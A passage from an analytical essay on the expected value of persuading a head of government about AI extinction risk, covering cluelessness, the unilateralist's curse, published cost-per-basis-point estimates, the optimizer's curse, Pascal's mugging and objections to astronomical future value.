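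The premise that later failures are worse also needs care when we are measuring the probability of extinction. In a footnote to the argument, the philosophers concede that above a fatal height, a longer fall makes little difference to the climber, though they add that an AI might do worse things than kill everyone. If the first failure would kill everyone with or without the measure, delaying it does no harm and gives people more time. A first failure that killed 10,000 people would be terrible, but it wouldn't be extinction. Letting it happen would lower the risk of extinction only if people then stopped or changed course, and AI companies might carry on.

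The philosophers illustrate the same difficulty with a hypothetical case. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will be on the town, which has fifteen times as many people, but of course you should still save the village. They reply that the AI case is less certain, since a small disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one, and they agree that judging such cases takes more than comparing first failures.

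Some requests to powerful people could still raise the risk. The philosophers point out that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and may become dangerous sooner, though they offer no data on how strong this effect is. The concern would apply to a leader who sponsors a reassuring safety certificate and lets development continue at full speed, but not to a limit on how powerful the systems may become. The philosophers mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that their argument might support.

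### Reversals that nobody has foreseen

A donor who has checked a leader against every known mechanism may still have missed one. Bostrom calls an idea that would overturn a conclusion, rather than just adjust it, a "crucial consideration". He compares finding one to the experience of a hiker who is working out exactly which direction to take and how much water to carry, then discovers that the compass magnet has come loose.

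Such ideas can come in sequences, each reversing the last. Bostrom gives the example of whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules:

- Fund it, for the sake of medicine and clean energy.
- Don't fund it, because it could produce new weapons of mass destruction.
- Fund it, because otherwise less responsible people will develop it.
- Don't add money, because the responsible people are already ahead and need time to prepare.
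- Start a huge project at once, because nobody will prepare seriously until one exists, and a project that starts early will take longer.
- Oppose funding, because superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round, so it is better for superintelligence to come first.
- Don't oppose it, because the scientists will stop cooperating.

Bostrom sees no reason to think that the sequence ends there. An envoy should also expect a busy leader to stop somewhere along it. A leader who stops at the thought that responsible people must develop advanced AI first will start a rival project, even if the envoy had a good answer but ran out of time to give it.

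Since such reversals keep turning up, Bostrom advises people to change their estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to require. For the donor, this means moving *q* towards 0.5. If she thinks it is 0.7 but sees a 30% chance that some unknown consideration makes her judgment no better than chance, *q* becomes 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the benefit and harm would be equal, the attempt loses 30% of its expected value but is still worth making. If the harm would be twice the benefit, the break-even probability is about 0.67, so the attempt is worth making at 0.7 but not at 0.64.

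Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, asks when unknown consequences should count. If you stop to help an old lady across a road, you both delay other people by a few seconds. That changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and those children affect everyone after them. These effects will almost certainly matter more than the help did, and the good and bad ones won't actually cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the total will differ from zero by about 80 times the size of one effect on average. This gap grows with the square root of the number of effects.

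But the unforeseeable effects do balance out in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing to help her does. Greaves calls these cases of simple cluelessness, and thinks we can compare the two actions by their foreseeable effects alone.

This reasoning assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. A standard objection is that the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If you know nothing about a book's colour, dividing the possibilities into red and not red suggests a 50% chance of red, but counting red, blue, yellow and every other colour separately suggests a much smaller chance. Greaves replies that this puzzle rules out only an unrestricted version of the rule, and that the rule can safely be applied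 to the two stories about the old lady because they match so exactly. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that the problem is worse than she believes.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are definite reasons to expect one action to have better unforeseen effects than another, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The arguments aren't symmetric, so one can't assume that they cancel out.

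Approaching a leader is a complex case because the reasons to expect restraint (a leader can sign treaties and has a family) differ in kind from the reasons to expect a race (a leader answers to generals and has rivals abroad). It would be a mistake to set *q* at exactly 0.5 just because these reasons are hard to weigh.

Greaves considers representing this kind of doubt with a set of probabilities instead of one. If every value of *q* between 0.35 and 0.8 seems defensible, the expected effect of the illustrative attempt ranges from a 0.009 basis point increase in risk to a 0.018 basis point reduction. Under one rule, both going ahead and staying at home are permissible. Under a stricter rule, neither is, and under a third, it is indeterminate whether they are. Greaves thinks the third best captures how uncomfortable such choices feel. But she notes that choosing a career or deciding whether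 to have children has the same structure, and most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. So the discomfort may not be much of a guide to whether to act.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, goes much further. He starts from unawareness, meaning that we can imagine some outcomes only vaguely and have never thought of others. He holds that an impartial reason to prefer one action must rest on its having better expected consequences overall, and argues that our knowledge of total consequences is too vague to compare any two actions. He concludes that nobody who cares impartially about everything that will ever happen has a justified preference between any two actions on those grounds. An earlier essay, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), sets out a version of expected value that allows for unawareness, but denies that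 it lets us rank strategies.

DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown effects cancel, a view he quotes from the philosopher William MacAskill. He says that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects differs from knowing that they are symmetrical, and that each new discovery should change one's view of what else remains undiscovered. A commenter, Robi Rahman, objected that information about the direction of our errors is good news, since we can correct for it. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and it is unclear what the correction should be. He seems to be right about this, at least in the case of a leader. The known mechanisms of harm are specific, and a donor who has just thought of a new one can't assume that an undiscovered mechanism offsets it.

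Another reply is that people's judgments need only be slightly better than chance. A critic named Lewis points to forecasters, who do better than chance on hard questions about world politics. DiGiovanni thinks we can trust an intuition about consequences when we understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. He thinks we have neither for the whole future. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too vague to trust. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that cluelessness should make people modest, but denies that impartial reasons must rest on an estimate of total welfare.

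The donor's question is narrower than DiGiovanni's. She wants to know whether a particular leader will make extinction more or less likely, and an inquiry can find ordinary evidence about what he will do, which is the sort of question forecasters have experience with. There is much less evidence about how a given action would change the risk, and none about whether the distant future would be good. Even if DiGiovanni is right, his argument does not favour leaving the leader alone, because it applies to every pair of actions. It does not favour the research grant or the bank account either. DiGiovanni adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

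### When any one group can act

The leader may also hear from other groups, which changes what a favourable estimate means. Suppose an approach is really worth −1, in arbitrary units, and each group that could make it estimates its value with a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A group will favour the approach only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* groups favours it is therefore 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which rises quickly as *N* grows.

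| Number of independent groups | Chance that at least one favours the harmful approach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. No group in the model is selfish or biased on average, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Their examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, and the release required only one person to think it was a good idea.

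The curse also works in reverse when everyone's cooperation is necessary. If ten countries must all ratify a treaty, the most pessimistic one decides whether it passes. An envoy could therefore face the curse twice, first when too many groups want to approach the leader, and again when the leader wants an agreement that any of several other governments can block.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. One is for the groups to share and discuss their evidence. But this takes time, the groups may not know about one another, and sometimes sharing the information is the act in dispute. If a group tells nine others about a planned private meeting with a president, the plan may not stay private.

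Alternatively, each group can require a higher estimate before it acts. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid below their own valuations, because the winner is usually the one who overestimated. Suppose the true values of possible approaches also follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four. With four groups and a threshold of 1, the harmful approach goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of half the time. But an approach worth +1, which would almost always have gone ahead before, now fails to go ahead about 6% of the time. To set the threshold, a group also has to know roughly how many other groups there are, and people are bad at this sort of calculation.

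The third remedy is to let someone else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as allowing only the tallest of ten people to act, cuts the chance of the harmful approach from 82% to 16%. Under a majority vote, where at least six of the ten must agree, the harmful approach passes about once in 500 votes, while one worth +1 passes almost 99% of the time. American microbiologists did something like this by consensus in 1974, when they suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different sources. They agreed on guidelines at a conference the following February.

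Those good results depend on independent errors. People who worry about AI extinction read many of the same essays and talk to each other, so they may make the same mistake. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance of the harmful approach would be 16% with or without a vote. There would be no curse, but also no benefit from consulting anyone. Bostrom and colleagues point out another flaw in a vote among the groups capable of acting. Those who decided long ago that approaching leaders was a bad idea never built the contacts, so they don't get a vote.

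The remedies can also prevent good acts. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the original paper's admission that history doesn't clearly support conformity. The original paper replies that people may remember the unilateral acts that went well and forget the others, and suggests that earlier societies were so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects all agents.

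The practical question for the donor is why nobody else has gone to see the leader. If other groups could easily have gone and chose not to, their choice is evidence against her estimate of *q*, but if they couldn't get a meeting, their absence is almost no evidence at all. Calling two or three of them would often settle which it is, and would be much easier than holding a vote.

### Asking for less

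Bostrom first advises people who suspect they have missed a crucial consideration not to act hastily, particularly in ways they can't undo. For someone approaching a leader, this favours narrow, reversible requests. "Take charge of the AI problem" leaves the leader to decide what the problem is, and any of the harmful responses would count as doing what the envoy asked. It is harder to misread a request that the government's own scientists review the largest AI systems for six months before the government gives their makers any more support. That request also has an end date, and anyone can check whether the leader carried it out.

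Suppose, as before, that the broad ask would remove 20 basis points of risk if it went well and add 20 if it went badly. The narrow ask would remove only 10, but because the leader can reverse it, a bad result would add only 5. The narrow ask therefore breaks even at a 33% chance of going well (5 ÷ 15), compared with 50% for the broad ask.

| Chance that the action lowers the risk | Net basis points removed, broad ask | Net basis points removed, narrow ask |
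|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 8.5 |

The narrow ask is better when *q* is below 0.6. Above that, it is worse because its benefit is smaller. But a leader is probably more willing to order a review than to confront an industry. If the narrow ask raised the chance of action from 30% to 45%, the whole attempt would be worth slightly more with it even when *q* is 0.7 (0.0124 basis points against 0.012).

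The next government can cancel a good reversible measure as easily as a bad one. Reversibility also limits only the harm that comes from the measure itself. A review can end after six months, but a leader who learned from the envoy that AI might decide the next war will still know it. If that knowledge adds another 5 basis points to the harm in the bad case, the narrow ask's break-even probability rises back to 50%.

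## Published cost-effectiveness estimates and how far to trust them

A donor who doesn't want to guess every input can consult published estimates. Most of them cover AI safety research or existential risk work in general. The closest to an estimate for persuading a leader are Eric Neyman's calculation for Alex Bores's congressional campaign and ControlAI's claims about what its budget could achieve, but neither is about persuading one person in one meeting. The published figures are therefore most useful for judging what else the money could buy.

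### What safety research achieves

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms equal one basis point. In 2023, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum used three simple models to estimate how many microdooms one more AI safety professional averts.

In the simplest model, the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, the risk falls by 10 percentage points, and each newcomer contributes equally. Dividing the 10 points among 9,650 newcomers gives about 0.001 points each, or 10 microdooms. In another model, 100,000 people would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, and the effect grows with the logarithm of their number. The next person to join a field of 350 then averts 20% ÷ (350 × ln 100,000), which is roughly the 49 microdooms that the author reports. In a field of 3,500, the next person would avert only 5. In the last model, the most effective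 tenth of people have 90% of the effect, so the average person averts 286 microdooms but the median person only 31.

If a career costs $2 million, an illustrative figure for ten years at $200,000 a year, then 10 microdooms per career works out at $20 million per basis point of risk reduction, and 49 at about $4 million. These prices depend on how much the whole field achieves, which is an assumption in the models. The logarithmic curve implies that the first 350 people had already removed about 10 percentage points of risk, which would be an extraordinary achievement for such a small group.

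*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* uses the same top-down method with a much smaller total. The forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote it for SoGive, a charity evaluator, and published it in July 2026. He guesses that the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. He also guesses that the community has 300 to 10,000 members, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years. These ranges give a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $27 million.

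The mean price in the same model is $94 billion per basis point. It is so high because in some simulated cases the community achieves almost nothing, which makes the price of a basis point enormous, and those cases dominate the average. Expected-value reasoning needs the average reduction in risk per dollar instead. In Sempere's model that is 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. The same set of guesses can therefore yield $7.4 million, $27 million or $94 billion, depending on how the results are summarized, and quoting only one figure leaves that choice undisclosed.

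Sempere counts only the benefits of safety research because he considers technical work relatively harmless, but he doubts that the community's overall effect is positive. Its members helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their warnings that AI would be powerful may have attracted people who wanted that power. As an illustration, a 30% chance that the work does as much harm as it would otherwise do good would reduce its expected benefit by 60% and raise the $7.4 million estimate to $18.5 million.

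*Introducing Impact List* (2026) describes a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the expected good of their donations, partly in the hope that they will want to move up. The site measures work on existential risk in cost per microprobability, which is the cost of changing an event's probability by one in a million. A commenter discussing the site gave its figure for AI safety as $1.2 million per microprobability, or $120 million per basis point. He compared this with published models of what AI safety would achieve after the field had already spent $3 billion. The median of those models was $2.5 million per microprobability, or $250 million per basis point.

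The two figures are close, but that is weak evidence for either, because language models produced most of the site's estimates and relied heavily on research that effective altruists had already published. The site also does not separate marginal effects from average ones or check whether someone else would have given the money. Its creator calls the quality of the analysis uneven and invites human experts to improve it.

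Estimates with a narrower scope are not much more precise. Marie Buhl, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated the cost of lowering existential risk by preparing to produce food quickly after a nuclear war. The first version of her estimate took about ten hours. She put the cost at $260 million per basis point, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, a factor of more than a thousand.

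### Where the funding bars came from

A funding bar is the most a funder will pay for a given reduction in risk. The best-known one is $100 million per basis point, which a forum user called Linch posted on 27 November 2021 in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*. Linch was comfortable funding projects at that price if the estimates were resilient, meaning that further research would be unlikely to change them much. For urgent grants, Linch raised the bar to $300 million. At $1 billion, Linch leaned against funding the project but still favoured some research into it.

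When asked where the numbers came from, Linch described working backwards from the price of a project, which Linch declined to name. In the previous few years, people had gone from rejecting the project to thinking it worth funding, though they had learned nothing particularly important about it. Linch adjusted the price for possible bias in favour of the project and for money that might arrive later. A friend had reached a slightly lower figure by dividing all the movement's money by all the remaining risk and discounting for diminishing returns.

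Another participant assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risk, do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. If those charities save a life for $4,250 and reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth 800,000 lives, then that reduction must cost between $34 million and $340 million. The participant said this was the wrong way to find the answer because it starts with the conclusion.

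A user called Khorton calculated the $3.5 billion bar without reference to any project, by multiplying 7 billion people by the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life through a good charity and taking one ten-thousandth of the result. Sempere included future people, discounted at 5% a year, which multiplies the figure by 20 to give $70 billion. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, used $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. It meant this as a cautious floor for comparing work on existential risk with global health, and expected AI work to be cheaper.

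In September 2022, Linch worried that other people would build on the $100 million to $1 billion range and create an information cascade, in which each person relies on the last and nobody adds evidence. By then Linch also thought there were more reasons to raise the figures than to lower them. Two other estimates do build on the range. According to Sempere, one unpublished attempt to price everything in effective altruism works backwards from it. A comparison of causes on the forum values general work on existential risk at $125 to $1,250 per life, which is the same range divided by 800,000. The apparent agreement among these three documents may therefore reflect only one person's view of one project.

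Mistakes can spread in the same way. Sempere writes in a review that Rethink Priorities' default assumptions imply a cost of $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, based on a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so those inputs give $133 million to $333 million per basis point. If the 0.6% is a share of the existing risk, the cost is even higher.

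Sempere also derives two bars from first principles. For the lower one, he supposes that the people trying to reduce existential risk spend everything they have and eliminate the risk entirely. With $3 billion to $15 billion available and a risk of 7% to 30%, the average price would be about $5.4 million per basis point, and he thinks funders should eagerly take anything cheaper. For the upper bar, he imagines the largest project humanity could manage, which employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. At the midpoint of each range on a log scale, the project costs about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. If an intervention costs more than this per basis point, even the whole world could not pay to eliminate the risk with it.

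### What a basis point is worth

Sempere illustrates the difference between worth and price with headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him, and he would have paid $6,000 if he had to, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Economists who ask how much a country should spend on AI risk are mostly estimating what reducing the risk is worth.

American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, based on how much people pay for small reductions in risk and, for example, how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies this value by a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. By this calculation, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year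 each. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

If one basis point is worth $1,000 to each of 330 million Americans, it is worth $330 billion to the country, or 3,300 times Linch's lower bar. A donor could use that figure to justify almost any safety project that removed a basis point, but it is not evidence that a particular project would remove one.

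Jones is clear that one must also multiply by the effectiveness of the spending. His formula for the best share of income to spend, *s*, is

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years when annual consumption is $56,000. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%. The value of life is based on decades of research into how people trade money against danger, while the effectiveness is a number Jones finds plausible.

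His full model includes an explicit assumption about how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, half of the 1% risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, or 25 basis points. For the United States, that is more than $1 trillion per basis point, over ten thousand times Linch's lower bar. Optimal spending in the model is still 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

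That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the baseline. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 a person and reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. Jones's approximation values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158%. The March 2025 draft seems to compare ten years of spending with one year of consumption, and if so, its optimum is much too high. The broader argument could still hold, because safety spending may be far more effective than the baseline assumes. Even at $1 billion per basis point of risk removed, it would be a bargain for the country.

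Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same kind of cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They propose a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

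- At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

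The measures pass the test comfortably, and would pass with any risk reduction above 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. But they also put the total risk over the decade at about 1.85%, so a 0.5-point reduction would mean removing more than a quarter of it.

To support the 0.1 points, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The claim that the measures would do so is a judgment, though it seems a modest one. The estimate also provides very little evidence about AI on its own, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemise, and preparation for pandemics accounts for most of the rest.

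A donor can't learn from either argument whether an envoy can persuade anyone. The arguments might still be useful to the envoy, because a head of government has officials who can check cost-benefit analyses and already use them for roads and air pollution.

The table gives each figure in dollars per basis point.

| Source | Date | What the figure measures | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
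| Microdooms, equal contributions | 2023 | Effect of one more career at an illustrative $2 million | $20 million |
| Microdooms, diminishing returns | 2023 | The same | $4 million |
| *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* | published 2026 | Average effect of the AI safety community | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| *Introducing Impact List* | 2026 | Effect of donations to AI safety | $120 million |
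| Sempere's lower bar | published 2026 | All available money for all the risk | $5.4 million |
| Linch's bar | 2021 | Willingness to fund | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Sempere's upper bar | published 2026 | The largest project humanity could manage | about $3 billion |
| Khorton's bar | 2021 | Worth of people now alive, at charity prices | $3.5 billion |
| Open Philanthropy's figure | by 2021 | A floor for comparison with global health | $20 billion |
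| Shulman and Thornley | forthcoming | Worth to Americans, discounted | $65 billion |
| Sempere's earlier figure | 2021 | Worth including future people | $70 billion |
| Jones | 2025 | Worth to Americans at $10 million a life | $330 billion |

At $167 million per basis point, the illustrative approach to a leader looks mediocre against the first four rows of the table, which are the relevant comparison. It is cheap compared with the lower half, but that is no recommendation, because almost anything would be.

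### Why the best estimate is usually too high

Anyone who picks the most attractive row in a table like this is likely to be disappointed. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this tendency the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose a donor compares ten equally good projects, and each estimate has a random error that is typically a factor of ten in either direction. On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The project that looks best will therefore typically look about 35 times as good as it is (10^1.54), even if nobody was biased or dishonest. The overestimate grows as the donor compares more projects.

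In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should not take cost-effectiveness estimates literally, even when they are unbiased. He said donors should start with a prior, a view of how good projects of this kind usually are, and adjust it only as far as the estimate's reliability warrants. Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of correction.

It is easiest to do this on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold improvement is one unit. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves on that scale, the donor should keep this fraction of the distance between the prior median and the estimate:

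(prior standard deviation)² ÷ [(prior standard deviation)² + (error standard deviation)²]

On a base-10 log scale, a prior standard deviation of 1 means that about two thirds of projects lie within a factor of ten of the median. An estimate of 100 times the median is 2 units above it. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 2, the donor should move 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 of the way from the median to the estimate, which is 0.4 units. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, the donor should now rate a project that looked 100 times as good as the median at about 2.5 times as good. The result depends heavily on the size of the error.

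| Standard deviation of the error | Fraction of the distance kept | What an estimate of 100 times the median becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 times |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.6 times |

The 2.5 is a median, but expected value depends on the mean. On this scale, the mean for an ordinary project is about 14 times the prior median, because a few projects are extremely good. The mean for the project with the impressive estimate is about 21 times the prior median. Its expected value, the measure that matters to the donor, is therefore only about one and a half times that of a project picked at random, which hardly justifies the effort of the calculation.

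When the errors differ in size, the adjustment can also change the ranking. If research has an estimate of 10 times the median with an error of 0.5, the adjustment reduces it to 6.3 times. Research then ranks above the earlier project, whose unadjusted estimate was ten times higher. The estimate for approaching a leader probably has one of the larger errors because it depends on a long chain of guesses.

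If the prior median is Sempere's $27 million per basis point, with a prior standard deviation of 1 and an error of 2, the adjustment raises the forum commenter's suggestion that slowing AI might cost $1 million per basis point to about $14 million. The illustrative estimate for approaching a leader falls from $167 million to just under $40 million, because the adjustment pulls every estimate toward the prior median. The approach looks better only because the calculation assumes that briefing a president is the same kind of activity as funding safety research. If most such briefings achieve nothing and some do harm, the prior should be less favorable and include negative effects, and the adjustment would not improve the estimate this way.

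Some people reply that the best opportunities are hundreds of times better than the typical one, so heavy shrinkage would make a donor miss them. This reply has some merit. If the prior standard deviation in the worked case is 2 instead of 1, the estimate of 100 times the median shrinks only to 10 times the median. The third microdoom model has this kind of wide spread, since the mean risk averted per professional is higher than the amount averted by the professional at the 90th percentile.

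Suppose the prior has even heavier tails, so that projects ten times as good are ten times as rare, however far up the scale one goes. If the typical error is a factor of ten, the donor should then divide any sufficiently high estimate by about 200. Under the earlier bell-curve prior she would divide an estimate of a million times the median by 1,000, so the heavier tail calls for less shrinkage of the most extreme estimates. But the divisor grows very quickly with the error, from about 4 when the error's standard deviation is half an order of magnitude to more than a billion when it is two orders. Heavy tails are a good reason to take a striking estimate seriously only if the evidence behind it is good. Under such a prior, a very high estimate from a noisy method almost certainly comes from an ordinary project and a large error.

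### Pascal's mugging

Expected value can also favour an option with a tiny chance of success if the prize is large enough. In the standard story, a stranger promises an astronomically large benefit in return for your wallet. However low a probability you give his promise, he can name a benefit so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument for believing in God. He has since complained that people use the phrase for any appeal with high stakes, even when the probability isn't low.

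Thornley (2026), who also worked on the cost-benefit analysis, argues that whether work on AI risk is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that you make the difference. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong in April 2026, rejects both the critics' claim that the work is a mugging and the defenders' frequent reply that it can't be one because the probability of doom is high. Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that's no reason to pay, because the chance that the stranger can change the result is negligible.

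Thornley thinks that for AI this probability is high enough. The situation is unsettled, and he says his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI laboratories, so they can influence someone who influences someone else. He doesn't give a number, except to say that it far exceeds one in a "bajillion". If, for illustration, each of four people in the chain had a 10% chance of persuading the next, the message would get through once in 10,000 times. If the final person's action would remove 20 basis points of risk, the expected reduction is 0.002 basis points, or a one in 5 million chance of averting catastrophe.

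The donor's examples involve probabilities of similar size. An expected reduction of 0.012 basis points for $2 million is equivalent to a chance of about one in 830,000. People routinely take precautions against risks of that size. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots train for it, and most of us admire them for it. One difference is that airlines make millions of flights, so they can learn from records whether a precaution works. There are no such records for extinction, so a one in a million estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without anybody noticing.

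Commenters on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* raised two other points. First, people who cite a high probability of doom are often talking about what a government should do. A government plausibly can change the outcome, so for a government the high risk does answer the charge of Pascal's mugging. Second, small contributions add up. If 10,000 altruists each reduce the risk by 0.01 basis points, together they reduce it by a percentage point, and it would be strange to tell every one of them not to contribute.

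Adding up small chances of success works best when people's contributions are separate, as with researchers on different problems or voters in an election. It works much less well for persuading a head of government. Ten thousand people can't each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of persuading the same president, because their chances all depend on how open that president is to the argument. The small chances that these attempts make things worse also add up.

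The Bayesian adjustment gives a more general defence against muggers. This version uses an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one, with a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the error in any claim is as large as the claim itself, a claimed benefit of *X* shrinks to *X* ÷ (1 + *X*²). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the mugger does worse by promising more. Under a heavy-tailed prior, promising more may not hurt him, which is one reason people still argue about the problem.

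Measuring risk reduction in basis points also provides some protection, because nobody can remove more than 10,000 of them, so a tiny probability of success gives a tiny expected reduction. The numbers become astronomical only when someone converts basis points into future lives.

### Thorstad's objections to astronomical value

Some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, do make that conversion. Some of them have estimated that 10³⁶ people could eventually live in the galaxy. If so, averting one microdoom saves 10³⁰ lives in expectation, and no work on malaria or poverty could save as many. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that such figures assume humanity will survive for an extremely long time once it gets past the present danger.

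His basic model makes this exact. It gives each century of human existence a value *v* and assumes that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If people survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + …, which adds up to *v* ÷ *r*. Eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of getting that value by *r*, so the gain is *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *v*. Eliminating the risk is therefore worth one century of human existence, whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

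For one basis point, the gain is 0.0001 × *v* ÷ *r*, and here a high risk makes the work less valuable.

| Risk of extinction in every century | Expected gain from removing one basis point this century |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18 days of human existence |
| 1% | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 10 years |
| 0.01% | 100 years |

Someone who thinks that the risk is 20% this century and will stay that high in later centuries can't also claim that reducing it now has astronomical value, because later dangers would probably destroy most of what was saved.

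Thorstad also thinks that people confuse risk over the whole future with risk in one period. Reducing the total risk over the next billion years by even a millionth of one percent would mean raising the chance of surviving all 10 million centuries to at least one in 100 million. The risk in each century would then have to be less than about two in a million. To achieve that, an action would have to make humanity safer than it now has any prospect of being, and keep it that way.

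The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. If humanity is passing through a time of perils, with a high risk for a century or so and a very low one afterwards, a pessimist can believe both that extinction is a serious risk now and that the future could be enormously valuable. Superintelligence is the most common reason for expecting risk to fall this way, because an AI that people could control might protect them from pandemics, war and rival AIs. Thorstad answers that such a large fall in risk, lasting for millions of years, needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. This reason for optimism also assumes that superintelligence turns out well, which the people who fear it think is unlikely. Another reply is that later centuries may be worth far more than this one if people settle other planets. That raises the value of survival, but the total expected value is still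 limited unless the growth in value keeps outpacing the risk.

Shulman and Thornley avoid this argument by counting only people alive now or soon to be born. They also think it is a mistake to ask democratic governments to act on the astronomical value of the far future, since this would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. An envoy to a head of government has the same reason not to appeal to that value.

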